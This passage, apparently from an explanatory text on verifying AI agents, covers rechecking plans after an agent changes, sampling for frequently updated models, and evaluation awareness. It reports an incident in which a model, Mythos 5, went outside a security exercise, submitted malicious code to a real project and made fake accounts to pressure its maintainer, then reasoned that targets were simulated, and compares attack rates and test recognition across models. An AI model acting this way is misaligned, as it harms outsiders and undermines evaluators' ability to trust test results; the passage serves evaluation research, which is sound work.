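Engineers can apply the same idea to language-model agents by leaving the model unrestricted and verifying only a small guard, as VeriGuard does. This works when a rule about actions can express what matters, but works badly when the judgement itself needs checking, such as whether a customer's story justifies an exception to the refund policy. Neither a short list of plans nor a guard simple enough to verify can capture that judgement. For such tasks the objection seems right, and testers have to rely on sampled runs.

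### When an agent changes after the check

A proof covers the agent as it was when the checker ran. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2011) asks when an agent that learns while in use needs a new proof. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. Gordon considers this law too general to check, so she replaces it with specific properties, such as "Never delete a user's file."

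Gordon's agents follow plans that consist of states and steps between them, and each step has a condition that specifies which actions lead to it. An agent verifies its plan before starting work and again after changing the plan to suit new circumstances. If the new check fails, the counterexample helps the agent choose a different change. Gordon's main example is a lander on another planet with two rovers, one of which must never deliver data while the lander is transmitting to Earth.

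Some changes need no new check. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the action "transmit" from its plan. Every trace it can still produce was possible before, so if all the old traces met the specification, the remaining ones do too. Adding a step can create new traces, so it can break any kind of rule. Moving a condition from one step to another has mixed effects.

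| Change to a single plan | Rules that forbid an action | Rules that require a response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a step or narrow its condition | Still hold | Still hold |
| Move a condition to an existing step from the same state, or make the agent stay where it is | Still hold | May fail |
| Move a condition to a new step to another state | May fail | May fail |
| Add a step or widen its condition | May fail | May fail |

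Suppose a change to the five-state model of the customer-service agent lets the agent stay in state D, where it reads the order record, instead of going on to answer. The agent takes no action that it couldn't take before, so it breaks no ban. But it may now stay in D forever and never answer the customer.

The bans in this table forbid an action, or a combination of simultaneous actions, at every moment. They don't cover rules about sequence, such as "no data access before authentication". Suppose the agent has a separate route to the order record for customers who have already logged in. A change that sends failed identity lookups along that route makes no new action possible, because the agent could already fail a lookup and could already read a record. But the agent now reads the record straight after a failed lookup, which breaks the authentication rule.

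The top row also has a limitation, because Gordon counts only endless runs. If the programmer deletes the only action that leads out of D, the agent gets stuck after reading a record. Its run ends and isn't counted, so the rule that every request gets an answer still holds even though the agent can't answer. To rule out useless plans, Gordon wants the learner to check that a changed plan still has at least one endless run, but an agent that waits in state A forever would pass that check.

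When a change requires a new check and the old plan passed, the checker can concentrate on the part of the plan that the change affects, because any new violation must involve a changed step. In Gordon's experiments, one such method was up to half a billion times faster than a standard check. Speed matters because these agents change their plans in the field.

Separate components also limit how much work engineers have to repeat. With the method in *Verifying autonomous systems*, engineers who learn more about the environment can revise their argument about its effects without repeating the model check of the agent's decisions.

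### Models that developers update often

Further training of a language model adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can list which steps it has added or deleted. The training could make any action more likely in any situation, so the safe rows of Gordon's table don't apply. Developers also have to collect evidence from sampled runs again. Suppose a company updates its agent every week and wants 95% confidence each time that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of scenarios. It needs about 300 failure-free runs per update, or 15,600 a year. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 1.6 million a year.

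Rerunning every scenario that an earlier version failed takes much less work and is worth doing, but it shows only whether the known faults have returned. Similarly, Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent that learns its users' values could store what it has learned as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios while it is running, and warn people if the users' preferences conflict with standard ethics. They think current methods may be unable to formally verify agents whose values exist only inside a trained network.

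A proof about a guard still holds after the model is replaced if the proof allows the model to choose any action, as Fang's approach does. If the guard is made stricter, the bans still hold, but the agent may no longer be able to finish its work. A company that updates its model often therefore has good reason to put its most important bans in the guard and test everything else by repeated sampling, including whether the agent is still useful.

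### When an agent recognises a test

An engineer can design an agent to meet most of the requirements in the first table. An agent built with LISA also has stable behaviour, because it chooses the same plans in a test as in real use if the test produces the same beliefs. But a language model's choices can depend on anything in the text it receives, including signs that it is being tested, and nobody knows all the signs that affect those choices.

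An agent that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would never do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. If it suspects that someone is evaluating its behavior, it may instead act better than usual, and the test will understate the danger.

In July 2026 an accident gave researchers a chance to study this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted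 malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas". According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers didn't yet know in August how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, evidence that he was real should have stopped it.

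In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the run. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary to stay within the model's limits. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

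After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its actions didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (95% Wilson interval: 4% to 30%).

The model's answers were therefore a poor guide to its actions, and telling it that the target was real made no measurable difference. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even when they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap depended on the question, and it was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. A tester can't question an agent instead of running the test, or assume that the agent will behave better once it has evidence that its target is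 real.

The replays were also simulations, so a model that recognised this could have ignored the statement that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They think the problem is much smaller for Mythos 5.

Mythos 5's statements that the maintainer was simulated also rested on poor reasoning. It often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes took dates in 2026 as a sign that the scenario was simulated, although it was itself released in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". If they are right,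 some of what looks like test recognition is a justification for finishing the task.

### How often models say they are being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises, running each exercise two to five times per model. They checked whether the model would attack an outsider and searched its written reasoning for signs that it had recognised the simulation.

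| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Recognising the simulation doesn't explain most of these differences. Six of the models rarely said that their tool results were fabricated, yet their attack rates ranged from 0% to 60%. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, since it may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. Even so, its instructions put outsiders off limits, real or not.

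Suspecting a test of conduct is a separate matter, and the evidence suggests that it does affect behavior. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models mentioned it much more often and attacked far less. When Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts from the replays, they found that models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack. The fall from 60% to zero may therefore reflect better conduct, better detection of tests, or both, and the researchers say they can't tell which. None of these experiments varied only the models' suspicion.

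A tester can estimate how much recognition might weaken her results. Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without a failure but recognises the test in 90% of them. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 30 runs are informative. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. In general, the tester has to divide the limit by the share of runs in which the agent didn't recognise the test.

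That share is difficult to measure. Mythos 5 mentioned a test of conduct in 2% of runs, but it identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. The question may have prompted the suspicion, or the model may have noticed signs that it never wrote down. The 1% limit hardly changes with the first figure but rises to 1.8% with the second.

Models also produce false statements that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI of 0.76% for real tasks inside the company. Because most tasks are real, even this low rate can make most such statements false. Suppose a model makes them in 24% of tests and 0.76% of real tasks, and one task in a thousand is a test. Out of a million tasks, 240 would produce a true statement and about 7,600 a false one, so 97% of the statements would be false.

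Such mistakes have already had consequences. In four cases, a Claude model got into real systems after testers had wrongly told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Krentsel and colleagues mention three of these cases, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds the fourth.

For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. An agent that attacks simulated targets may mistake a real one for a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the agent recognises the test, because it may behave differently when it sees no sign of one.
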